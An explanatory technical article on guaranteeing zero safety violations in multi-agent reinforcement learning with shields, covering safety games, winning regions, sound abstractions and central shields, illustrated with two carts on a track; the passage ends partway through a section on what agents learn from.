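# Guaranteeing zero safety violations in multi-agent reinforcement learning with a known transition model

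## Several learning agents, a known transition model and what counts as a violation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to increase the agent's reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act at the same time in one environment. Examples include robots in a warehouse, cars at a junction and drones in shared airspace.

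Reinforcement learning agents can collide or damage their surroundings, especially early in training, before they have learned what their actions do. One line of research tries to prevent all such accidents from the first training step. It uses a shield, a program between the agents and the environment that checks the chosen actions against a model of what can happen next and lets through only those that keep the system safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) developed the method for a single learning agent, and *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended it to several.

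### Joint actions, and two carts on a track

The usual model of several agents in one environment is the Markov game. In the definition ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use, agents 1 to $n$ all observe the current state $s$, which comes from a finite set $S$. At each time step, every agent $i$ picks an action $a^i$ from its set of available actions $A^i$, and these choices form the joint action $a=(a^1,\dots,a^n)$. The transition function $P$ gives the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that state $s'$ follows when the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$. Agent $i$ then receives the reward $R^i(s,a,s')$. It looks for a policy that maximizes the expected sum $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t R^i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With only one agent, the Markov game is a Markov decision process, the model used in most of the single-agent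 literature.

Depending on their rewards, the agents can be teammates, rivals or something in between. For safety, it matters more that the transition model $P$ depends on the joint action, because an agent that knows only its own action does not know what will happen next.

A small example shows how much hangs on this. Two carts face each other on a straight track, $g$ cells apart, each with a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. In each step a cart changes its speed by at most one and then advances by its new speed:

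$$v_i' = v_i + a^i \ \text{ with } a^i\in\{-1,0,+1\}, \qquad g' = g - v_1' - v_2'.$$

A state is a triple $(g, v_1, v_2)$ of the gap and the two carts' speeds. Speeds stay between 0 and 2, so a stationary cart cannot brake and a cart at full speed cannot accelerate. The carts cannot reverse, so the gap never grows. A gap below 1 is a collision.

In the state $(6,1,1)$, if cart 1 accelerates while cart 2 holds its speed, the carts reach $(3,2,1)$, from which both can still brake to a halt with two cells to spare. If both accelerate, they reach $(2,2,2)$. Even the hardest braking then only slows each cart to speed 1, so both roll forward one more cell and the gap closes to 0. The state $(2,2,2)$ is a doomed state, meaning that no violation has happened yet but the agents can no longer rule one out, whatever they choose. So at $(6,1,1)$ it is safe for either cart to accelerate alone, but not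 for both to accelerate together.

### Why training causes accidents

A learning agent starts without knowing $P$ or the rewards and learns about them by trying actions. In $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, a common method, the agent picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the best action it knows. In their survey of safe reinforcement learning, García and Fernández give the example of a hovering helicopter, which may crash repeatedly under this kind of exploration.

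Random actions can still cause crashes after the agents have learned to avoid them. Suppose both carts have learned to hold their speed at $(6,1,1)$, but each still acts at random one step in ten. Each then accelerates with probability $0.1 \times \tfrac13$, so both accelerate together once in 900 visits to that state on average. A training run that visits the state 90,000 times would contain about 100 crashes from this source alone.

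Penalizing collisions in the reward does not guarantee that agents will avoid them. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe two robots on a small grid map that earn 10 points for reaching a goal cell and lose 1 for bumping into each other. The robots still collide during training because they learn from the penalty only after they collide. Collisions may also continue after training, because the policy with the highest total reward may be one that reaches goals faster but causes some collisions.

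*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent trained with and without a shield. The agent flies a delivery drone through a grid of buildings, and the shield's model treats a second drone as if it were trying to ram the first. Both versions of the agent received a negative reward for every violation. Over five training runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and reached a similar reward, but it accumulated violations while learning. The shielded agent had none and learned the task in a fraction of the time. The speed-up is specific to this task, where the hard part was avoiding the other drone and the shield handled that. A restrictive shield can also slow learning, according to the same overview.

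### Stating what must never happen

A shield needs a safety specification, a precise statement of what must never happen. In the simplest case the designer marks some states as unsafe, and a run of the system is safe if it never enters one. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, has a compact way of writing this:

$$\Box\,\neg\,\textit{unsafe}$$

The box means "always" and the hook means "not", so the formula reads "always not unsafe". Some authors write G, for "globally", instead of the box. For the carts, the specification is $\Box(g \ge 1)$.

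When time advances in steps, a definition of the unsafe states can miss a collision that happens between steps. Two robots in neighbouring cells that swap places have driven through each other, but they never share a cell at any time step. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' formula for their grid therefore forbids a distance of 0 and also, at a distance of 1, every joint action that would bring the robots together or make them swap places. The carts need no such addition, because if they stand one cell apart and both advance by one, the gap becomes −1, which is below the minimum of 1.

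Some specifications cover more than one time step. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry, and whose inflow valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Whether the valve may close now depends on when it opened. The standard method translates the specification into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the relevant history, here how long ago the valve last moved. The environment's state and the automaton's state together form a combined state, and a violation again means reaching an unsafe one. Most of the literature can therefore define violations by sets of unsafe states without losing generality.

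All these requirements are safety properties, which means that if a run violates one, some finite beginning of the run already proves the violation, whatever happens afterwards. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is instead a liveness property. No finite record can refute it, because however long the drone has been circling, it might still arrive. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, since "the drone arrives within 30 minutes" is violated once 30 minutes have passed without an arrival. A shield can try to prevent violations of a safety property by blocking actions, because each violation happens at a definite moment. Blocking alone does not ensure that the agents achieve anything, since two carts that never move also satisfy $\Box(g \ge 1)$.

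### Three aims under one name

"Safe" has no single meaning in this field. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) collects at least five definitions. Under one, an agent is safe if it never reaches a state that humans have labelled unsafe; under another, if it acts in accordance with human desires; and under a third, if it can get from any state it visits to any other. Even among papers that define safety mathematically, the word refers to three quite different aims.

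The strictest guarantee is that no possible run contains a violation, so even one crash in a billion episodes would disprove it. Classical shields aim for this guarantee, and it is the only one of the three that should be called "zero violations".

A weaker aim is to keep the probability of a violation below a threshold:

$$\Pr(\text{the run reaches an unsafe state}) \le \lambda.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$ per episode, a fleet can crash in about 100 of 10,000 episodes and still comply. The period over which violations are counted also matters. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that an event with some small probability at any time will eventually happen with probability one, so such guarantees often cover only a fixed number of steps. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) distinguishes a high probability of safety over the entire run from the weaker guarantee of a high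 probability at each step. If each step is safe with probability 99.9 per cent, independently of the others, a run of 1,000 steps stays safe with a probability of only about 37 per cent.

The third aim bounds an average. The designer assigns a cost to undesirable events and asks that the expected total stay within a budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le c,$$

where $C$ is the cost and $\gamma_c$ a discount factor for costs. Du, Gou and Cai (2025), in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, count collisions as cost in a navigation task with two agents, two obstacles and episodes of 100 steps. They trained once with a budget of 1 and once with a budget of 6. In both cases the average cost settled around the budget, at roughly 0.01 and 0.06 per agent and step. The algorithm did its job, and the agents went on colliding at about the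 rate the budget allowed. An average also says little about the worst case: 99 clean episodes and one with 100 collisions average out to one collision per episode.

Budgets and thresholds can still be reasonable. If a drone can't rule out erratic behavior by another aircraft, it may be impossible to guarantee zero collisions, and a low risk may be acceptable. But two papers on "safe" multi-agent learning may offer entirely different guarantees.

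At a threshold of exactly zero, the probabilistic aim is equivalent to the strict aim that no possible run leads to a violation, at least in a finite model. A violation of a safety property shows after finitely many steps, so the probability of any possible run to a violation is a product of finitely many positive numbers, which is positive. Whether the aim is met therefore depends only on which probabilities are zero, not on the sizes of the others.

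### What "known model" means

This makes the assumption of a known model weaker than it sounds. Nobody has to know $P$. It is enough to know, for each state and joint action, the set of states that can follow:

$$T(s,a) = \{\, s' \in S \mid P(s,a,s') > 0 \,\}.$$

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) define this object for a single agent and consider it much more realistic to know than exact probabilities. They then estimate the missing probabilities from data because they want guarantees with a threshold, but this step is unnecessary for zero violations. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) describe the same reduction for several agents as replacing probabilities with possibilities.

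The drawback is that rare events count as much as frequent ones, because $T$ records only which successors are possible, not how likely they are. Suppose that the rail is sometimes wet and that a cart which tries to brake from speed 2 to speed 1 may fail to slow down. $T$ is the same whether this happens once in ten attempts or once in ten million.

The model can also be an abstraction, a simplified transition model that leaves out most of the world. On a track of 100 cells, two carts can occupy 4,950 different pairs of cells, but a collision depends only on the distance between them, which has 99 possible values. With nine combinations of speeds, this reduces 44,550 states to 891. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use distances between agents this way, and they suggest that low-resolution satellite images could provide the rough map needed by a team of search-and-rescue robots. Alshiekh and colleagues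 use even less information in their water tank example. The designer knows that the tank holds 100 litres, that between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and that between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open. From this, the designer can work out that the valve must not open when the level is above 93 litres, because it then has to stay open for three seconds and there may be no outflow during that time.

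An abstraction supports the guarantee only if it is sound. Let $h$ be the function that assigns to each real state its simplified counterpart, and let $\hat T$ be the transition model on the simplified states. Soundness requires that every real transition have a counterpart,

$$P(s,a,s')>0 \ \Rightarrow\ h(s') \in \hat T(h(s),a),$$

and that every unsafe real state correspond to a simplified state that the designer has marked as unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues put the condition in terms of whole runs: any sequence of events that the real process can produce must also be possible in the abstraction. The reverse need not hold.

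Including a transition that never occurs therefore makes the shield too restrictive, while omitting one that does occur can make it unsafe. The wet rail shows both errors. Suppose first that the brakes never fail but a cautious designer has included the failure in the model. Since the model does not specify how often the failure can occur, the shield must allow for it at every step. A cart at speed 2 might then never slow down, so the shield forbids speed 2 at any distance. The carts travel safely but more slowly than necessary. Now suppose that the brakes do fail sometimes and the designer has left this out. In the model, the state $(3,2,2)$ is safe because both carts can brake to speed 1 and stop with a gap of 1. On the real track, one cart can brake while the other slips, which leaves a gap of $3-1-2=0$.

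A designer in doubt can therefore add transitions to the model, but with too many, no action is safe and the shield can permit nothing. The method itself cannot correct for missing transitions. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, behaviour that departs from the abstraction counts as a success for the shield by definition, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model.

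Agents still have a lot to learn when the model is known, because the model covers only what bears on safety. It contains no rewards. For example, the energy the water tank's heater uses depends on the water level in a way that isn't known in advance, so the agent has to learn it. The model also omits probabilities, which determine how well a policy does on average, and details such as the carts' exact positions. With several agents, each also has to learn how the others tend to behave. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) had divided the work along similar lines in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, before shields entered reinforcement learning. They first computed a permissive set of safe strategies, then let the agent explore within it to learn an unknown cost function.

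### Why the agents cannot start from nothing

The agents cannot also learn the transition model and still be guaranteed to avoid every violation. Suppose two environments are identical except that a particular joint action in a particular state is fatal in one of them. Until the agents try that action in that state, they observe the same things in both environments. Any learning rule that leads them to try it causes a violation in the environment where it is fatal, and any rule that never does forgoes whatever the action would have brought them in the other. In practice, as García and Fernández point out, an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state as undesirable.

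The problem is worse with several agents. Even if two carts have each accelerated a thousand times without harm, accelerating at the same time may still be unsafe. The number of such combinations multiplies with each added agent.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a much more general result of the same kind. An agent that is certain to approach optimal behaviour in every environment a computer could simulate must keep trying everything. Provided that the true environment does not offer near-perfect rewards forever, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently impossible. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or so confined that it could not even destroy itself. Much of the field avoids this problem by assuming that every state can be reached from every other, which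 amounts to assuming that every mistake is reversible. The theorem does not undermine shields, because it concerns agents that cannot rule out any computable environment beforehand, whereas a known transition model rules out a great many. The paper's own solution also relies on outside knowledge, by having a mentor do the exploring.

Inferring danger from similar situations, as people do in unfamiliar places, relies on the prior knowledge that similar situations behave similarly. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) makes this explicit by starting with a set of states known to be safe and a statistical assumption about how smoothly safety varies between states. It guarantees safety with high probability, not certainty. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), the learner starts with less prior knowledge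 and receives a signal whenever damage occurs. It identifies all unsafe actions within a finite expected time, so the damage eventually stops, but it learns by causing some damage. The guarantees weaken roughly in step with the prior knowledge. Training in a simulator also requires prior knowledge, because a simulator is itself a transition model that someone had to know enough to write.

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes that anyone who wants a safety guarantee during learning must accept that the agent may never explore parts of the state space. If the best policy passes through a region that cannot be certified as safe using the model, shielded agents will not find it.

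### The conditions of the guarantee

A shield prevents every violation if the system starts in the winning region $W$, the set of states from which some choice of joint actions avoids violations forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits a joint action only if every successor that the model lists for it lies in $W$. Each permitted joint action therefore leads to a state in $W$, where at least one joint action is again permitted. The system thus stays in $W$, which contains no unsafe states, so no violation ever occurs.

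The argument does not depend on rewards, the learning algorithm or how far training has progressed. It holds even for agents that act at random or try to crash, so the guarantee can start with the first training step. Brorholt and colleagues state in their 2024 paper that every run of every policy under a shield is safe. This result requires four conditions.

1. **The model is sound.** Every transition that can really happen has its counterpart in the model. This is the most demanding condition. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remark that existing methods typically assume known safety-relevant dynamics and that practice seldom meets this requirement. They mean the transition probabilities too, which zero violations do not call for, but a complete list of possible successors can be hard enough to come by.

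2. **The shield can observe the safety-relevant state.** It need not see everything, but it must see what the specification and the model refer to. Koenighofer and colleagues give the example of a vision system: a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot make sure that the camera software recognises an obstacle as one. Small errors are enough. If the distance sensor on the track reads 7 when the true gap is 6, the shield will let both carts accelerate from speed 1, since $(7,1,1)$ leads to $(3,2,2)$, from which they could still stop. The real carts arrive in $(2,2,2)$ and crash.

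3. **Every action passes the check.** A manual override that bypasses the shield voids the guarantee, and so does a worker who gives one of the carts a push. An agent outside the shield's control is permissible only if the model counts it as part of the environment and includes every move it could make, like the second drone in the experiment above.

4. **The system starts in the winning region.** From a doomed state no shield can promise anything, however good its model. For two carts one can check by hand that $(6,1,1)$ qualifies and $(2,2,2)$ does not. With more agents, or a specification with a memory, inspection no longer works, and a program has to compute the region before training begins.

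## Computing the states from which violations can always be avoided

Programs compute the winning region by solving a safety game between two players. The first player chooses the actions of all the agents, and the second chooses how the environment responds. The first player wins if the system never enters an unsafe state, and the winning region is the set of states from which that player can guarantee a win.

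### One player for the agents, one for the environment

Each round starts in some state $s$. The agents' player picks a joint action $a$, and the environment's player then picks the next state from $T(s,a)$, the set of successors the model allows. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) defines this game for a single controller, with finitely many states and at least one successor for every state and action. The definition stays the same when $a$ is a joint action, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues solve essentially the same game for several agents.

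The agents a central shield controls are all on one side of the game, even if they compete for reward, because the game is used only to determine what the shield can enforce. The shield can block any joint action, whatever the agents' goals. Any agent it does not control belongs on the environment's side.

The calculation treats the environment as an opponent because zero violations means that even the unluckiest possible run must be safe, and a player who always picks the worst successor produces that run. The environment's player moves second, knowing the joint action, so the agents' player cannot win by guessing the successor correctly.

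A strategy for the agents' player specifies which joint actions the agents may take in each state. Ehlers and Moldovan (2012), in *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games*, note that a player who can win a safety game can do so with a strategy that depends only on the current state. They also note that in each state, one of the two players has a winning strategy. So if the agents' player cannot guarantee safety from a state, the environment's player can force a violation.

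### Specifications with a memory

The game needs a set of unsafe states. The carts' specification, $\Box(g\ge 1)$, gives one directly, but a rule about the order of events does not. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, illustrate the difference with a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A table of forbidden outputs covers these two rules. But green must also never pass from one road to the other without a step in which both lights are red, so whether the farm road may have green now depends on the highway's light in the previous step.

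An automaton can track this with three ordinary states (highway green, farm road green, both red) and an error state. From "highway green", it stays there if the highway light stays green and moves to "both red" if both lights turn red. If the farm road light turns green instead, it moves to the error state. A run breaks the rules exactly when the automaton reaches the error state.

The program then runs the automaton alongside the transition model. Let $\delta(q,a,s')$ be the state to which the automaton moves from $q$ when joint action $a$ leads to $s'$. The combined system, called the product, has pairs $(s,q)$ as its states and the transitions

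$$T^{\times}\big((s,q),a\big)=\{\,(s',\,\delta(q,a,s')) \mid s'\in T(s,a)\,\}.$$

A pair is unsafe if $q$ is the error state. Pairing the states makes the game larger, since each state of the model may now appear once for each state of the automaton.

For their water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues obtained a product with 602 states, only a few of which are losing. Solving it shows that the valve must not close before the level has reached 4 litres, a limit that is not in the specification. The limit is needed because the valve, once closed, has to stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres may flow out. The level might also hold steady, but safety cannot depend on that.

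The carts' specification needs no memory. Its automaton has one ordinary state and an error state, so the product is just the model with the collisions marked.

### Deleting states until none has to go

The algorithm that solves the game is short:

1. Start with the set of all safe states.
2. Delete every state in which each joint action has at least one possible successor outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

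In symbols, $W_0$ is the set of safe states, and

$$W_{k+1}=\{\,s\in W_k \mid \text{there is a joint action } a \text{ with } T(s,a)\subseteq W_k\,\}.$$

The first round removes the states from which the environment's player can force a violation in the next step. Those states then count as outside the set, so the second round removes the states from which the player can force a violation within two steps. Each later round extends this by one step.

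With gaps from 1 to 5 and three speeds for each cart, there are 45 collision-free states. The gap never grows, so one can solve this part of the track without considering larger gaps.

At gap 1, the carts avoid a collision only if both stand still in the next step. A cart at speed 2 can slow only to speed 1, so the first round deletes the five states in which at least one cart has speed 2. At gap 2, the carts have one cell to spare. If one cart has speed 2, it can slow to 1 and use that cell while the other stops or stays still. If both have speed 2, they need two cells, so the algorithm deletes $(2,2,2)$. From gap 3 on, even two carts at full speed can brake without colliding in the next step, so the algorithm deletes no states.

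In the second round the algorithm checks the 39 remaining states again. In each of them, braking as hard as possible leads to a state in which neither cart has speed 2, and the first round deleted no such state. The second round therefore deletes nothing, and the algorithm stops. The winning region consists of the states with

$$g\ \ge\ 1+(\text{number of carts at speed 2}).$$

A cart at speed 2 needs one cell to stop, while a slower cart can stop immediately. The six deleted states are those from which a violation is unavoidable.

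The algorithm needs only one round of deletions for the carts whose brakes always work. On the wet rail, where braking from speed 2 can fail, it deletes twelve states in the first round, nine in the second and four in the third, leaving the 20 states in which neither cart has speed 2. It deletes the state $(5,2,0)$, for example, only in the third round because a crash from there takes three brake failures in a row, which shrink the gap from 5 to 3, then to 1, then to −1.

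### Why the algorithm finds the largest possible set

The algorithm must stop because there are finitely many states, every round except the last deletes at least one, and deleted states never return. After deleting a state, a program only has to recheck the states with a transition into it, because only they can lose an option. With this kind of bookkeeping, the running time is proportional to the number of transitions, the bound given in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023). The computation is hard with many agents because the game is so large.

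When the algorithm stops, every state left in the set $W$ has a joint action whose possible successors all lie in $W$. The player controlling the agents can choose such an action at every step and stay in $W$ forever, so every state in $W$ is winning.

It remains to show that the algorithm deletes no winning states. Let $V$ be any set of safe states in which the agents' player could stay forever, and suppose the algorithm deletes a member of $V$. Let $s$ be a member deleted in the first round in which this happens. All of $V$ is still in the algorithm's set at the start of that round. Some joint action at $s$ has all its successors in $V$, and therefore in the set, so the algorithm would not delete $s$, a contradiction. Hence $W$ contains every such $V$, including the set of all winning states, and no larger winning region exists.

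Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer (2014), in *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games*, describe the same computation in terms of the states to avoid. They start with the bad states and keep adding states from which the opponent can force the game into the set built so far. The final set is called the attractor of the bad states, and the winning region is everything outside it.

Geeraerts and colleagues focus on exploiting regularities to save time and memory. In the cart example, increasing the gap never turns a winning state into a losing one. A program can therefore store the smallest winning gap for each of the nine combinations of speeds, instead of storing whether each of the 891 combinations of gap and speeds on the 100-cell track is winning. They use orderings of this kind both to shorten the search and to compress its result.

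### From the winning region to the most permissive shield

Once the program has computed $W$, a single line defines the shield, which permits only joint actions that are sure to keep the system in $W$:

$$\lambda(s)=\{\,a \mid T(s,a)\subseteq W\,\}.$$

This differs from checking only whether the next step causes a collision. In state $(3,1,1)$, suppose cart 1 accelerates to speed 2 and cart 2 stops. The gap shrinks from 3 to 1, which a one-step collision check allows. But the new state, $(1,2,0)$, is doomed, because cart 1 cannot slow below speed 1 in the next step and only one cell separates it from cart 2. The shield therefore blocks the move, and at $(3,1,1)$ it permits only speeds 0 and 1 for each cart. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal has happened.

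The table lists pairs of new speeds, so $(2,0)$ means that cart 1 advances at speed 2 and cart 2 stands still. A cart can change its speed by only one per step, so the pairs available depend on the carts' current speeds.

| Gap | New speeds that the shield permits | Speeds that avoid a collision in this step but that the shield blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) | none |
| 2 | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | none |
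| 3 | the same and (1,1) | (2,0), (0,2) |
| 4 | the same and (2,0), (0,2) | (2,1), (1,2) |
| 5 | the same and (2,1), (1,2) | (2,2) |

In the table, the shield permits the new speeds if the two carts together need at most $g-1$ cells. A cart moving at speed 1 needs one cell, and a cart moving at speed 2 needs three, two for the step and one to stop afterwards. When the gap is at least 7, both carts can move at full speed, so the shield never interferes.

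A shield that guarantees safety can permit only the joint actions in $\lambda(s)$. Any other joint action has at least one possible successor outside $W$, and the environment's player can move there and force a violation. Since $\lambda$ itself guarantees safety, it is the unique most permissive shield. Brorholt and colleagues describe it equivalently as the union of all shields, which permits an action in a state if at least one shield does.

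However, "most permissive" is relative to the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever their shield blocks an action, there is some environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which a violation would be possible after that action whatever the agent did next. The real environment may be more benign than that one.

Uniqueness also depends on having one central shield that permits or blocks whole joint actions. At $(6,1,1)$, a rule that allows only cart 1 to accelerate is safe, and so is a rule that allows only cart 2 to. If each cart follows its own list of permitted actions, merging the two rules lets both carts accelerate and crash. A central shield can let either cart accelerate alone while blocking both from accelerating together.

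For goals other than safety, a most permissive strategy usually does not exist. Suppose a drone must eventually deliver its parcel. A strategy that lets it circle up to any fixed number of times first still achieves the goal. But a strategy that allows every move allowed by any of these strategies lets the drone circle forever. *Permissive strategies*, by Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, proves for a broad class of games that a winning strategy that includes all others exists only if the game is essentially a safety game.

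*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that probabilistic safety also lacks a most permissive shield. One source of the difficulty is that agents with different risks can look the same to a shield based only on what has happened so far. Suppose the permitted risk is 1 per cent and a route has two shortcuts, each with a 1 per cent chance of a crash. An agent that always takes both exceeds the limit, with a risk of 1.99 per cent. An agent that tosses a coin beforehand and takes either both or neither stays within it, with a risk of just under 1 per cent. The shield cannot tell the two agents apart when they reach the second shortcut. With a threshold of zero, this problem disappears because any chance of a crash rules out an action.

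### Why no run violates the specification

Let $s_t$ be the state after $t$ steps. Induction on $t$ shows that $s_t$ lies in $W$ for every $t$, and the proof uses all four of the guarantee's conditions.

By the fourth condition the system starts in the winning region, so $s_0\in W$.

Now suppose that $s_t\in W$. The shield can observe the safety-relevant state (the second condition), so it looks up the correct set of permitted joint actions, $\lambda(s_t)$. It always has at least one joint action to allow, because the algorithm would have deleted $s_t$ if $\lambda(s_t)$ were empty. Every joint action must pass the shield's check before the agents carry it out (the third condition), so $a_t\in\lambda(s_t)$. Because the model is sound (the first condition), the next state $s_{t+1}$ is in $T(s_t,a_t)$, and all states in $T(s_t,a_t)$ lie in $W$ by the definition of $\lambda$. Hence $s_{t+1}\in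 W$, which completes the induction step.

$W$ contains no unsafe states, so the run never enters one. If the model is an abstraction, the same argument applies to the simplified state $h(s_t)$.

The argument fails at any step where a condition does not hold. For example, a brake failure that the model omits can take the carts from $(4,2,2)$ to the doomed state $(1,2,1)$, where $\lambda$ is empty and the shield cannot permit any action.

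### From hardware to learning agents

The mathematics is much older than its use in machine learning. In supervisory control theory, engineers have long built "maximally permissive supervisors", which restrict a machine only as far as its specification requires. They construct the supervisor from an automaton. Schmuck, Moor and Schmidt show that this automaton can also be interpreted as a two-player game.

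Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for computer hardware. A chip design may be too complex to prove correct, or it may contain another company's components, with no source code available. They proposed leaving the design unchanged and attaching a small circuit that monitors its inputs and outputs and corrects an output when necessary. Earlier methods for enforcing rules on a running program could halt it or delay its actions until they were known to be safe. But a traffic-light controller must produce an output at every step, so its shield must correct errors immediately, without information about later steps.

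They required a shield to ensure that the combined system always satisfies the critical properties, and to change the design's outputs only when necessary and as little as possible. The second requirement matters because the design presumably does many useful things that the specification leaves out. Without this requirement, a shield could satisfy all three rules of the crossing by keeping both traffic lights red forever.

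In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. The hardware shield had been built from the specification alone because the design was expected to be usually right. An untrained agent is often wrong, and whether its action is dangerous depends on how it affects the physical world. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore added an abstraction of the environment to the game, which lets the shield rule out actions whose harm appears only several steps later. They also let the shield give the agent a set of permitted actions, so the agent can learn which one earns the most reward.

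Besides the work of Junges and colleagues, Alshiekh and colleagues cite an earlier method that combines safe strategies with learning. This 2015 method, by Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, starts from a strategy that allows several correct actions and uses reinforcement learning to choose among them. Unlike a shield, it does not work with function approximation, which lets an agent generalize across states too numerous to list, usually with a neural network. The computation needed to build a shield depends on the specification and the abstraction, and parts of the environment irrelevant to safety do not add to it.

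Computing the shield took negligible time in their small examples. It took 2 seconds for a robot in a 9-by-9 grid with walls and bombs, 0.6 seconds for a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, 2 seconds for a simulated car that had to avoid walls, and less than one second for the water tank. All of these examples have a single learning agent.

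## One shield that checks all agents' actions together

A central shield looks up the permitted joint actions $\lambda(s)$ in a table and enforces them on all the agents at once. It either removes the unsafe joint actions before the agents choose or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shielding. Both give the same safety guarantee, since only joint actions in $\lambda(s)$ reach the environment, but they differ in how the agents have to choose and what they learn from.

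### Removing unsafe actions before the choice

With a single agent, preemptive shielding is simple, because the agent just picks from the shield's list. If the agent's policy $\pi$ gives each action a probability, the program sets the probabilities of the unsafe actions to zero and scales up the rest:

$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b\in\lambda(s)}\pi(b\mid s)}\quad\text{for } a\in\lambda(s).$$

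Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey and benchmark of methods with hard guarantees, call this action masking.

Shielding is harder with several agents because a separate list of allowed actions for each agent cannot always describe which joint actions are safe. In state $(2,1,1)$, for example, the carts can choose among nine pairs of new speeds, but only $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are safe. If speed 1 is on both carts' lists, both may pick it and crash.

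*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) opens with an example that uses the same three pairs, where the team gets the most reward from $(1,0)$. A central shield can allow that pair. But if each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, each can choose only 0, so the team cannot choose $(1,0)$.

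A central shield can therefore remove exactly the unsafe joint actions in advance only if a single policy chooses for all agents. Adalat and colleagues include such a policy in their experiments, trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm that improves a policy using its own most recent experience. They use it as an upper benchmark for reward because it falls outside their setting, in which agents act separately. When agents choose independently, a central shield can keep all three pairs available only by acting after they choose.

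### Replacing unsafe actions after the choice

The central shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues works this way. Each time step goes as follows:

1. Every agent picks an action, and the shield receives the resulting joint action $a$.
2. If $a$ is safe in the current state, the shield passes it on. Otherwise it passes on a safe joint action $\bar a$ instead.
3. The environment carries out the joint action it receives and gives each agent its reward for that joint action.
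4. Every agent whose own action the shield changed also receives a fixed penalty.

In the paper's example of two robots in a corridor, one robot chooses to stay and the other chooses to move left into the first. The shield makes both stay, and only the robot that chose to move receives the penalty of 1.

As Alshiekh and colleagues point out, agents need not know about a shield that acts after they choose their actions, and such a shield also works for policies that have finished training. But a central shield has to collect every agent's choice before any agent moves, so all agents need a connection to it at every time step.

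### Changing as few agents' actions as possible

Both papers keep the rule from hardware shields that a shield should step in only when necessary, which they call minimal interference. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also require the shield to change the actions of as few agents as possible when it corrects an unsafe joint action.

For the carts in $(2,1,1)$, the two requirements together leave these corrections:

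| New speeds the carts choose | Corrections that change the fewest carts |
|---|---|
| (1,1) | (1,0) or (0,1) |
| (2,0) | (1,0) or (0,0) |
| (0,2) | (0,1) or (0,0) |
| (2,1) | (0,1) |
| (1,2) | (1,0) |
| (2,2) | (0,0), (1,0) or (0,1) |

The requirement counts how many agents the shield corrects and ignores how much each action changes. If cart 1 chooses speed 2 and cart 2 chooses to stop, the shield may slow cart 1 to speed 1 or halt it, and both corrections count as equally small.

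In four of the six cases, the shield needs a further rule to break the tie. The rule doesn't affect safety, but it can greatly affect the agents. Suppose the shield stops cart 1 whenever both carts choose to hold speed 1. Cart 2 can then hold its speed in this state every time without a correction, because if cart 1 chooses speed 1 or 2, the shield changes only cart 1's action. This effectively gives cart 2 the right of way, although the safety specification doesn't require it. A shield that broke the tie with a coin toss would share the corrections between the carts.

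### What the agents learn from

A learning algorithm updates its policy from records of the form "in this state, this action brought this reward and led to that state". With masking, the environment always carries out the action the agent chose, so each step produces one record, with no choice about which action to put in it.

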